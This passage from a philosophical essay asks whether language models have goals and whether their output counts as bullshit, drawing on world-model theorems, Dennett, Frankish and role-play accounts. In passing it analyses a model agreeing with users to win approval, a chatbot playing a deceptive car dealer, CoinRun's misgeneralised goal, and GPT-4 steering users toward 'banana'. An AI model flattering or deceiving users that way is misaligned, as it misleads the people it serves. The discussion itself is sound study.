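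A speaker whom every crowd boos would also count as a good regulator, because entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, not whether anybody wants it. The LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see the system's exact state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says premises like these are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

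*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a repaired version. If an agent can keep its situation within acceptable bounds, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates consistently as new input arrives. This result needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues stress that they belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The orator with one speech might believe only that he is facing a crowd he can please. In this sense, a thermostat has a model of the world, and so does every consistently successful bullshitter.

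### Agents that adapt and agents with many goals

A proof that an agent must have a substantial model has to assume a more capable agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered agents that keep making good decisions when conditions change. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge their risks without experimenting first, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

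Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes the best possible decision after any of a very large set of changes to its environment, provided it knows which change has happened. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, one can work out from the agent's decisions alone which factors in the environment influence which others, and how strongly. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, one can still recover an approximate causal model, which is more accurate the closer the decisions are to the best. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. This is rarely true of a speaker and a crowd, but Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the assumption.

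The model covers only the factors that directly or indirectly affect how well the agent does. If a bullshitter wants approval, his listeners' opinions and moods affect his success, so if he can cope with any change in them, he must have learned about them. The truth about his topic belongs in the model only if it affects their approval, for instance because they look things up.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its conditions. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to *n* steps,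 the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can question the agent about what it would do can then estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when *n* is 101, and 2.4 points when *n* is 1,001.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, a robot comedian has one joke and must tell it to ten audiences. Before it starts, it must bet on getting either at most *k* laughs or more than *k*. If the joke works 70% of the time, the chance of more than six laughs is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A robot that chooses well therefore bets on "more" when *k* is six or less and on "at most" when *k* is seven or more. An observer who sees it switch at seven can infer that the joke works between about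 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred audiences and a switch at seventy, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The robot's choices therefore contain an estimate of how often the joke works, even if the robot never calculates one.

This argument shows little about an agent with one narrow goal. If the robot only ever faces the bet at *k* = 5 and always chooses "more", an observer who assumes it is choosing well can infer only that the joke works more than about 55% of the time. A machine that can only choose "more" would do equally well without any estimate. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to reach its goals on its next step, it can choose perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. At most, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. Other single goals, such as crossing a desert, are far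 more demanding, and the theorems don't establish how much an agent that pursued nothing else would have to learn.

Later work makes the result more relevant to human audiences, whose opinions a speaker can't see directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to environments the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random, and reduces the number of goals an agent must master. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must represent a distinction its goals never test.

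Richens and colleagues show that a successful agent's behaviour contains information about the world. An almanac also contains such information, so none of this shows that the agent *knows* anything in the philosopher's sense. The researchers explicitly decline to conclude that it does, or to claim that an agent uses its model to plan.

### Fitness, truth and predatory fireflies

Some researchers go further and argue that success can favour a distorted picture of the world. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) addresses the common assumption that natural selection has given animals accurate perceptions because accuracy helps them survive. Its co-author, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, has long argued against this assumption under the slogan "fitness beats truth".

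An invented example shows how this could happen. Four pools contain one, two, three and four units of salt. Animals thrive if they drink from either of the middle two and fall ill if they drink from the others. The animals' eyes can send only two signals. In one species, one signal marks the two less salty pools and the other marks the two saltier ones. This reflects the true order of saltiness, but an animal that follows either signal picks a good pool only half the time. In another species, one signal marks the two middle pools and the other marks the two extremes. These animals can find a good pool every time, though they can't tell the saltiest pool from the least salty, and selection will favour them.

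*Objects of consciousness* compares perceptions to the icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps people use a file, but the file itself isn't blue or rectangular. On this view, an animal that sees a lion is responding to something real that almost certainly doesn't resemble a lion. In support, *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that the main function of a brain is to get the parts of the body where they should be for the organism to survive.

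The main objection is that truth and fitness usually go together. *Objects of consciousness* quotes a critic who says that when a tiger is charging at you, "truth works in the service of fitness", and who asks why animals have perceptual systems at all, and not just kaleidoscope eyes. The objection also applies to the pools. The successful species' signals are accurate about which pools contain a moderate amount of salt. They leave out the order of the pools, which makes no difference to an animal with one fixed need. If the animals sometimes needed a lot of salt and sometimes very little, signals that reflected the order would be more useful to them, much as an agent with many goals needs a fuller model than an agent with one. The example therefore supports the claim that success favours a selective picture, but it gives no reason to think that an animal can succeed without any accurate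 information.

Animal mimicry is closer to bullshitting, because the animal's success depends on an audience. Females of some North American *Photuris* fireflies prey on males of other species. When a male flashes his courtship signal, the *Photuris* female answers with the flash that a female of his species would give, and eats him if he comes close enough. Some females can imitate several species and match their answer to the male's signal. Natural selection explains why the flashes fit their audience so well, since females that attracted more prey would have tended to leave more offspring. This explanation doesn't require the female to know what her flash means to the male.

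Some orchids get a similar result without a nervous system. Their flowers look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. A botanist could learn a lot about what attracts male wasps by studying the flower, but the orchid presumably knows nothing. Neither the orchid nor the firefly is bullshitting, since neither makes a statement. But both show that a signal can influence its audience effectively even when the signaller knows nothing about that audience.

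The orchid's ignorance becomes a disadvantage when conditions change. If the species of wasp it attracts dies out, the orchid can't adjust its scent to suit another, whereas a swindler who moves to a new town can study his new victims and change his story. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent needs a causal model to succeed across many different conditions.

### The flatterer

Suppose a listener is equally likely to think an old painting is genuine or a copy, and he rewards a flatterer for agreeing with him. If the flatterer guesses the listener's view, he succeeds 50% of the time. If he follows a cue that is right about that view 80% of the time, perhaps the listener's tone of voice, he succeeds 80% of the time. He doesn't need to know whether the painting is genuine. An art historian who knew but couldn't read the listener would succeed only half the time by telling the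 truth, as long as listeners' views were unrelated to the truth.

A formula from Nayebi shows what the flatterer must be able to tell apart. When the cue points to X, saying X succeeds with probability 0.8 and saying Y with probability 0.2. If he goes against the cue a fraction *w* of the time, his success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6*w*, a proportional loss of 0.75*w*. To stay within 5% of the best possible rate, he can therefore go against the cue at most about 7% of the time. This requires his internal state to differ depending on which way the cue points. But it doesn't have to differ between a genuine painting and a copy, because the best thing to say is the same in both cases.

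To manage an audience, a speaker needs enough information to distinguish between listeners who need to hear different things. This may be easier for a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear than for a flatterer, since users often state their opinions.

Facts about the painting become useful when they are connected with how listeners react, for example because listeners are usually right. If 90% of listeners were right about such paintings, the art historian would please that 90% by telling the truth, and would do better than a flatterer whose cue is right 80% of the time.

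Another possibility is that listeners check. Suppose some of them look up the answer and then reward only a speaker who gave it, whatever they thought before. If their original views again have no connection with the truth, the success rates are as follows:

| What the speaker does | Nobody looks it up | 20% look it up | 60% look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the 80% cue | 80% | 74% | 62% |
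| Says what is true | 50% | 60% | 80% |

Following the cue and telling the truth work equally well when 37.5% of listeners look up the answer. If fewer do, even a flatterer who knows the truth does better by following the cue when the two conflict. If more do, a flatterer does better by telling the truth, which he can't do reliably without information about the painting. He also can't avoid this problem by changing the subject, as the cathedral guide could with his five claims.

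Follow-up questions also make it harder to succeed while ignorant. A flatterer who agrees that the painting is genuine may have to explain why, and his answers must be consistent with each other and with what the listener already knows. He now has a goal with many steps, so he needs to predict what this listener will ask and accept. If the listener is an expert, the flatterer will need to know much of what experts think about the painter. But unless someone tests the painting itself, he needs to learn only what the experts believe, and if they all share a mistake, knowing that mistake will help him more than knowing the truth.

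## What would count as a language model having a goal, and why do some deny that it has any?

The flatterer who gives opinions on old paintings wants a reward from his listener. A chatbot that agrees with its users might say the same things, but that alone doesn't show that it wants anything. Step 4 of the case against calling language models bullshitters is that they have no goals of their own. Whether this is true depends on what it takes to have a goal and on which of several things people mean by "the model's goal".

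### Four candidates

Suppose a mattress shop puts a chatbot on its website. One candidate for the chatbot's goal is its training objective, the quantity that the training algorithm raised by adjusting the weights. At first this was the probability of the correct next token, and later the reward model's score. The objective is a formula in the developers' software, and the shop could run the finished chatbot for years without anyone calculating the objective again.

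Another candidate is the purpose people have in making or using the chatbot. The shop wants to sell mattresses, the developer wants to sell access to the model, and the customer wants to stop waking up with a sore back.

Training may also have given the model a learned disposition, meaning a stable tendency to bring something about, such as the customer's approval. Finally, the shop might instruct the model to answer as Dora, a retired nurse who wants everybody to sleep well. The replies would then express a character's aims.

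These candidates can conflict. Suppose a customer says she needs a very soft mattress, but the shop has only firm ones left. The shop's purpose favours talking her into a firm one. A disposition to win approval favours telling her she is right. Dora would first ask about her back.

A model's training objective does not settle what goal, if any, the model has, even though training made the model what it is. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, to collect a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers trained a program to collect the coin, which was always at the far right. When they later put the coin directly in front of the program, it kept running to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, which during training had earned the same reward as getting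 the coin. Programs trained with the coin in many different places did go for it.

Training a base model only to predict the next token doesn't establish that the model aims only at prediction, or that it aims at anything. Similarly, a model that earned high ratings in RLHF may have learned to seek approval, but it may instead have learned to be accurate, or just to write long, polite answers, if doing so usually earned high ratings.

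### What it takes to have a goal

The American philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that purposes come from a history of selection. On Millikan's view, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and produce offspring with hearts. Dretske thought learning could do something similar within one lifetime, by putting an inner state in control of a movement because of what that state indicates.

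Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, extend this idea to language models, mainly to argue that the models' internal states can represent the world. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals reproduce. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while adjustments to weights are not. They argue that either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of what it would be to pursue it normally or abnormally.

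If being selected for something is enough to make it a goal, a base model's goal is to predict text, which doesn't involve affecting a listener. A chatbot's goals also include earning high ratings, which does. But selection may not be enough, since hearts have functions but don't want anything. Treating selection as enough can also lead to wrong predictions about what a system will do. In CoinRun, a program was rewarded for getting the coin but ran past it. On a selection account it was presumably malfunctioning, yet its next move would be easier to predict without assuming that its goal was the coin.

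The American philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of beliefs and desires on prediction. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. If this works reliably, and no simpler method would work as well, Dennett holds that the thing really has those beliefs and desires. A chess computer qualifies, because to predict its moves its opponent has to ask what it is trying to capture and what it expects in reply.

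Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the stance on ChatGPT with questions about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. The chatbot answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It went on to deny that he was in Rome on his wedding day, and it placed his bride in Berdychiv too. When Frankish mentioned a fan called Sally who wanted to see the town where her favourite author had married, it sent her to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these replies only by crediting the chatbot with a belief about where Balzac married. (In another trial, it put the wedding in Paris.)

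Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure of getting it anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

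This definition distinguishes Frankfurt's bullshitter from the liar quite well. If the crowd were certain to admire his patriotism anyway, the bullshitting orator would not need to give his speech. If they were certain only to believe that God helped the founders, he would still need to give it. The liar, who wants the town to believe in God's help, would not need to speak then.

Because it is hard to inspect what a program believes or values, Ward and colleagues also propose testing its behaviour by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make the user say "banana" once. When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana at the outset, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept steering towards bananas. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana"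 only after saying "monkey". It first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, then moved on to the banana once the user had mentioned a monkey.

In a third experiment, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Since GPT-4 stopped translating once the user was guaranteed to have this knowledge, a naive reading of the test is that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the mention of C-4 may have led it to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. On either explanation, rewording the prompt did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

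The test is also so easy to pass that a thermostat does, since it leaves the heating off in a room that is warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it matches the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and values if the agent acts optimally under every change to its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 arguably comes close to meeting these conditions, but concede that it is unclear how far this holds.

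On a stricter account, associated with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, a system wants something only if it has an internal state that represents the outcome and works together with its beliefs to produce behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that "language agents", programs that use a language model to act on plans and memories stored as written sentences, meet this condition. A stored note that reads "find a cheaper flight" functions as a desire if it steers what the program does next. *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges that someone who ties belief and desire to the particular workings of the human mind may reject this.

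If a language model has no stored plans, researchers would have to look for a desire in its internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the rules or the board. Researchers could use probes to read from the model's activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing that activity can show whether the model uses this information to choose its moves. But a model can represent the board without representing victory, and a model that had learned only which moves are legal would not need a desire to win. Researchers using this method to find a goal would need to identify an internal state that represents an end, such as a satisfied user, and show that changing that state redirects what the model says.

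### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish credits language models with millions of beliefs but denies that they want to inform, advise or persuade anybody. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe to something the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he finds no need that communication would satisfy for a language model. People have such desires because they are social animals who need one another to survive. A language model, he writes, is a static system that neither sustains nor reproduces itself.

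This leaves Frankish with a puzzle, because beliefs without desires don't lead to action. He proposes that a language model has one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by human standards. He takes these standards from the maxims of the British philosopher Paul Grice, which require a reply to be suitably informative, truthful or well evidenced, relevant and clear. Frankish prefers this goal to next-word prediction because the latter would require us to ascribe to the model a mass of detailed beliefs about word sequences in order to predict its replies about Balzac. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

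In Frankish's view, truthfulness is one of the rules of the chat game. He explains that ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed that Balzac married there and that the information was relevant. By Stokke and Fallis's test, a speaker isn't indifferent to the truth if she would have named another town had she believed Balzac married there instead. So if Frankish is right, a chatbot that plays the game well has a goal but isn't bullshitting, because its goal requires it to say what it believes, just as the scientist needs a true theory to win his Nobel Prize.

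The single desire Frankish ascribes to chatbots, to chat cooperatively, is also open to revision. By Dennett's standard, ascribing a desire for approval would be justified if it predicted a chatbot's replies better, for instance because the chatbot dropped correct answers whenever users disapproved of them. A chatbot's lack of needs doesn't rule this out. Frankish ascribes a desire to play chess to a computer that gains nothing from playing, and people often want things that do them no good, such as victory for a football team they have never met.

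Unlike Frankish, Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They defend the view that the models represent the world, but doubt that this is enough for a mind. Their main worry about desires is that a slight change to a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the replies as steps towards one end. They consider two responses. Perhaps every conversation creates a new agent, so that one wants to write poetry and the next wants to win at chess. Or perhaps one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. In that case the unstable answers would be evidence of lying, because what the model says would differ from what it believes.

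In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein add that coding agents now divide a large task into smaller ones, test their own work and try again when a plan fails. This is hard to describe without mentioning goals. But they also give three reasons for caution: users set these goals, sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and an agent's behavior comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

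The first two reasons seem weak. A junior lawyer takes her goals from her client and still pursues them, and a man who forgets everything overnight can spend the day trying to fix a boiler. Inconsistency is a more serious problem, because a system whose apparent aims change with the phrasing of a request may have many brief goals and none that lasts. Still, a brief goal could be enough for bullshitting, since an umbrella seller needs to want a sale only while the conversation lasts.

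### Speaking without anyone to speak for

Other objections are about whether language models can make claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions are behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, ChatGPT's sentence about Berdychiv was neither true nor false, and the model couldn't have been lying or bullshitting because it hadn't made a claim.

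That conclusion is hard to accept, because if a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, most people would say that its answer is false, whatever they think of its intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer a way to explain how the answer can be false without assuming that the model has a mind. Even new text might inherit its meaning from the human writing on which the model trained, somewhat as a photocopy inherits the meaning of the original. They think this explanation has difficulty with cases where models seem to invent new names for new things, since no earlier text used those names. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain such cases, and they hold that anyone who denies that models have desires needs to give an equally powerful explanation of their behaviour.

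Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, focus on responsibility rather than intention. They begin with Plato's complaint that a written text always needs its author to defend it. Someone who makes a claim commits to giving reasons for it if asked. A human bullshitter ignores this commitment, but other people can still hold him to it. They think nobody can hold a machine to such a commitment, just as a court couldn't jail a military drone for killing civilians, so a machine can't give testimony. When users take a chatbot's output as a report about the world, a "testimony gap" opens, because it is unclear who must answer for mistakes.

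A chatbot can produce reasons when a user asks for them, but Flenady and Sparrow could reply that producing reasons differs from being answerable for what one has said. But a speaker can have goals without being answerable. A three-year-old may say he has brushed his teeth because he wants his bedtime story, and few people would hold him answerable for the claim as they would an adult. Flenady and Sparrow themselves call chatbots' outputs bullshit. They conclude from their argument that universities shouldn't call chatbots tutors or collaborators, not that chatbots can't bullshit.

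The most sweeping objection is that calling a model indifferent to truth is a category mistake, because it applies a concept to the wrong sort of thing. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* compares it to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output, arguing that ChatGPT "doesn't care, because it cannot care", since it only computes which tokens are likely to come next.

The comparison counts against one kind of indifference, the attitude of somebody who shrugs when you tell her that her story is false, because a function has no attitudes. But the argument assumes that a language model has no beliefs or goals, so it can't also be evidence for step 4. Describing the computation doesn't establish that assumption either, because, as Frankish points out, neural mechanisms of some sort produce human speech too. On Dennett's account and Ward and colleagues', something that computes token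 probabilities could also have a goal if its behaviour showed the right pattern.

The same critic's later post, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, unintentionally illustrates the difficulty. It reports an informal, unscored comparison of ChatGPT with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on the same questions. Asked what happened to Gaul after Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was Roman, while DeepSeek tended to answer as if the question made sense. The critic concludes that DeepSeek more closely resembles a bullshitter but still denies that either model has attitudes. Both models compute token probabilities, so describing them that way doesn't capture how differently they respond to a false premise.

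### Playing a character

A more moderate denial grants that something in a conversation appears to have goals, but attributes them to a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. The developers write an opening that describes, say, a helpful assistant, and the model continues it as such an assistant would. They call the underlying system a simulator and the characters simulacra. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even pretend ones, and that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice for a user to uncover.

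Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a chatbot plays a character. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one, as a person would. It can produce each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They think it holds its character in the same way, as a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on.

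In their example, which is close to bullshitting, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only a car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To play the dealer well, the chatbot has to mislead each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. The cathedral guide uses the same skill when he tells only stories that the tourists can't look up. Shanahan and colleagues would say that the chatbot is playing a deceptive character and has no intention to deceive.

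When a human actor plays a dealer, we can say he is only pretending, because he has other aims and would stop if someone in the audience climbed on stage and wrote a real cheque. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that people who pretend keep their own identity alongside the one they adopt, while language models have no unique character to keep. The paper treats this as a reason to be wary of ascribing goals to models. But it also makes it less reassuring to say that a model playing a dealer is only pretending, since the model may have no other aims that would stop it from completing a real sale.

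Shanahan and colleagues partly concede this. When a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, they write, the distinction between playing at acting for itself and really doing so "starts to look a little moot". A buyer who is tricked out of money loses it either way. But a chatbot's goal may not last as long as a person's. A person who wants your money will usually still want it if you change the subject, whereas a few well-chosen sentences may get the chatbot to stop playing the dealer and play a poet instead. This difference is a matter of degree, and training could reduce it. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and they say it is unclear how further training affects their account.

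If characters do have goals, it is uncertain whether those goals belong to the model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters plausibly have minds that last through a conversation if an account like Dennett's is true. It locates these minds in the exchange between user and model, whereas the philosopher Jonathan Birch assumes that any such minds would be inside the model. On the paper's view, step 4 could be literally true, because the language model itself has no goals, and the customer on the mattress website could still be talking to a bullshitter called Dora.

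### Is a chatbot trying to pass as one of us?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, the University of Glasgow philosophers who claimed in 2024 that ChatGPT is bullshit, offer an argument that, if sound, would show that a chatbot has the kind of goal Frankfurt described. They call speech "hard bullshit" if the speaker is indifferent to its truth and also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to. "Soft bullshit" requires no such intention. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but think it may produce hard bullshit as well.

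They argue that ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech, so that it seems like an ordinary interlocutor with beliefs and intentions. They give two reasons to treat this function as an intention. First, a process much like artificial selection shaped the program, and selection gives functions a directedness similar to that of human intentions. Second, they apply Dennett's intentional stance. They claim that we predict ChatGPT badly if we suppose that it wants to convey the truth, and better if we suppose that it wants to seem like a normal speaker. They conclude that it is trying to mislead us about its agenda. They admit that this argument relies on controversial views about the mind and that ChatGPT may have intentions only in a non-literal sense.

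Hicks and his colleagues describe ChatGPT as posing as something with an agenda when it often has none. But if it intends to deceive us, it does have an agenda, and the impression it gives is partly correct. They could reply that it misleads us about *which* agenda it has, by seeming to want to inform us when it only wants to sound human. That is a better account of hard bullshit, but it requires the chatbot to have an aim, which their two reasons were supposed to establish.

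The argument from function doesn't establish that a language model has a goal. A hunter who carves wooden ducks and keeps only the designs that real ducks land beside will, after some years, have very convincing decoys. Selection has given the decoys the function of deceiving ducks, but only the hunter plans to deceive them. In the same way, a chatbot's function may be evidence only of its makers' goals. The people involved also differ in how deceptive they are, since a company that labels its product as a machine is hiding less than a student who hands in the product's essay as her own. Hicks and his colleagues say that somebody involved is trying to deceive the reader, which may often be true but doesn't give the chatbot a goal.

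The argument from prediction is more promising, but the evidence is mixed. If ChatGPT wished to seem like a normal speaker, we would expect it to give fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true, and chatbots have given many such answers. But we wouldn't expect it to name Berdychiv as the place where Balzac married, because most normal speakers don't know that. The wish also fits poorly with what ChatGPT told Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, that its use of "I" is a convention and not a sign of self-awareness, because a system trying to pass as a being with a mind would have had an obvious reason to say the opposite.

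Ward and colleagues' test suggests what better evidence would look like. A wooden duck floats the same way whether or not it fools real ducks. But if a chatbot has the goal of seeming like an ordinary speaker, its replies should change when that impression is at risk and when it is already secure, as GPT-4's replies changed once the user had said "banana".

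## Can something without goals still bullshit?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are most confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, the kind that needs no intention to mislead. They argue that it does so whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it trivially has no intention to convey the truth, so it is indifferent to whether its sentences are true. If it does have intentions, its aim would be to convince rather than to be accurate, because its designers built it to produce text that people can't tell from human writing. It would still be right more often than chance, since true sentences are often the convincing ones, but so would a good human bullshitter.

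The argument that ChatGPT has a bullshitter's intentions is weak. It infers the system's aim from its designers' aim, and the CoinRun program that ran past its coin shows why that is risky. Developers also want correct answers, and many now reward them in training. If Frankish is right about the chat game, ChatGPT has an intention but isn't indifferent to truth.

Hicks and his colleagues raise a problem with calling ChatGPT a bullshitter if it has no goals. A rock can't care about anything either, and they agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text itself and seems to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. They add that its function is to make its statements seem true.

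A telephone speaking clock also produces sentences itself, by joining recorded words into "the time is ten fifteen". The clock has no intention to convey the truth, yet it would be odd to accuse it of bullshitting callers when it gives them the right time. Hicks and his colleagues could answer that engineers built the clock to be accurate, whereas ChatGPT's developers built it to be convincing. But then ChatGPT's lack of intentions isn't what makes it a bullshitter, because the clock has none either. The relevant difference is how far each machine's output depends on the facts.

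Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that ChatGPT's output does depend on the truth, though indirectly. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. "Indifferent" can mean either having no concern for truth or producing output that doesn't depend on it. A compass is as indifferent as ChatGPT in the first sense, and this doesn't make it less useful. The second sense is at least partly false of ChatGPT. The argument by cases establishes only the first sense, but the complaint about ChatGPT requires the second.

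In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) object that calling ChatGPT's output even soft bullshit treats it too much like a person, because the definition of soft bullshit mentions an agenda and ChatGPT doesn't have one. This seems mistaken, since something with no agenda easily meets the condition of not intending to mislead anyone about it. They have a better point about the phrase "engaged in the business of outputting utterances". Hicks and his colleagues use it to distinguish ChatGPT from a rock, but Pantsar and Fabry deny that ChatGPT engages in anything in the way people do.

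### The bullshit machine

As a fallback, Hicks and his colleagues argue that the bullshitter is the person using ChatGPT and the program is a "bullshit machine". Their example is a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. He needs it to be on the right subject but doesn't care whether it is true, and he wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. They compare him to a student who fills an essay with long words from a thesaurus. That essay may be bullshit, but nobody would call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. They think ChatGPT is more than a thesaurus or a pen, though, because those can't create anything unless somebody directs them.

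This fits the student well, but not every user. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a *Scientific American* article by the same three philosophers, describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a legal brief and got citations to cases that didn't exist. If he believed the cases were real, he was careless, but he wasn't bullshitting. If ChatGPT has no goals, it wasn't trying to fool him either. The developers are the remaining candidates, but Pantsar and Fabry find no evidence that OpenAI's staff set out to deceive users about what the program is doing.

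So a machine can apparently produce bullshit without anyone bullshitting. Calling it a "bullshit machine" is fine if the phrase just means a machine that produces bullshit, but that use requires a definition of bullshit that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Answers that nothing has checked

The philosopher Sarah Fisher offered such a definition in 2024, after raising a different objection to the argument by cases. Saying something normally takes an intention to communicate. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If a language model has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says, even though the argument took its lack of intentions to guarantee that indifference.

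Fisher still thinks language models can bullshit. A chatbot's reply takes the place of a person's reply in a conversation, and unlike the stones, it does so because people designed it to. If you ask for the capital of France, the output conveys that it is Paris, even if nothing intended to tell you so. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a request for facts with a claim that the system hasn't assessed for truth. Requests for fiction don't count, because people who ask for a fairy tale don't expect reliable information.

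Some philosophers treat a chatbot's replies as assertions only in make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) explains this proposal with the constellation Orion. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, the pretence helps you find stars, and neither of you has to believe in a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a reader can treat a chatbot's sentence as an assertion in order to learn about the world. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that it works for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to more pretence about the chatbot. Calling a chatbot's answer "bullshit" gives the reader useful information if it means that nothing has checked the answer, but only adds to the fiction if it means that the chatbot doesn't care.

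Fisher illustrates her definition with two conversations. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major stepped too close to the water at a garden party and came out soaked but smiling. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it replied that there was no such widely known incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers.

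Two replies to one question can't establish that. OpenAI may have trained the model to doubt unfamiliar stories, and a model could generate the words "no historical record" without consulting any record. In that case, the November reply would also be mindless bullshit by Fisher's definition, although it was far more useful than the story about the pond.

Chatbots now routinely search the web or run a calculation before they answer, and when they do, they aren't bullshitting by Fisher's definition. This holds even if the answer is false or the source is bad, since people who honestly repeat a bad source aren't bullshitting either. In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that chatbots don't *necessarily* produce bullshit, because developers can connect them to a calculator or to Wikipedia. They argue that chatbots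 *usually* do, partly because the internet text they learn from contains so much of it.

Hicks and his colleagues had anticipated the point about searching. They argued that a chatbot predicts the words of its search query just as it predicts everything else, and uses the results to make its answer more convincing, not to pass on what it found. But this argument again assumes that the chatbot has a goal, since something without goals can't consult a database in order to be convincing or accurate.

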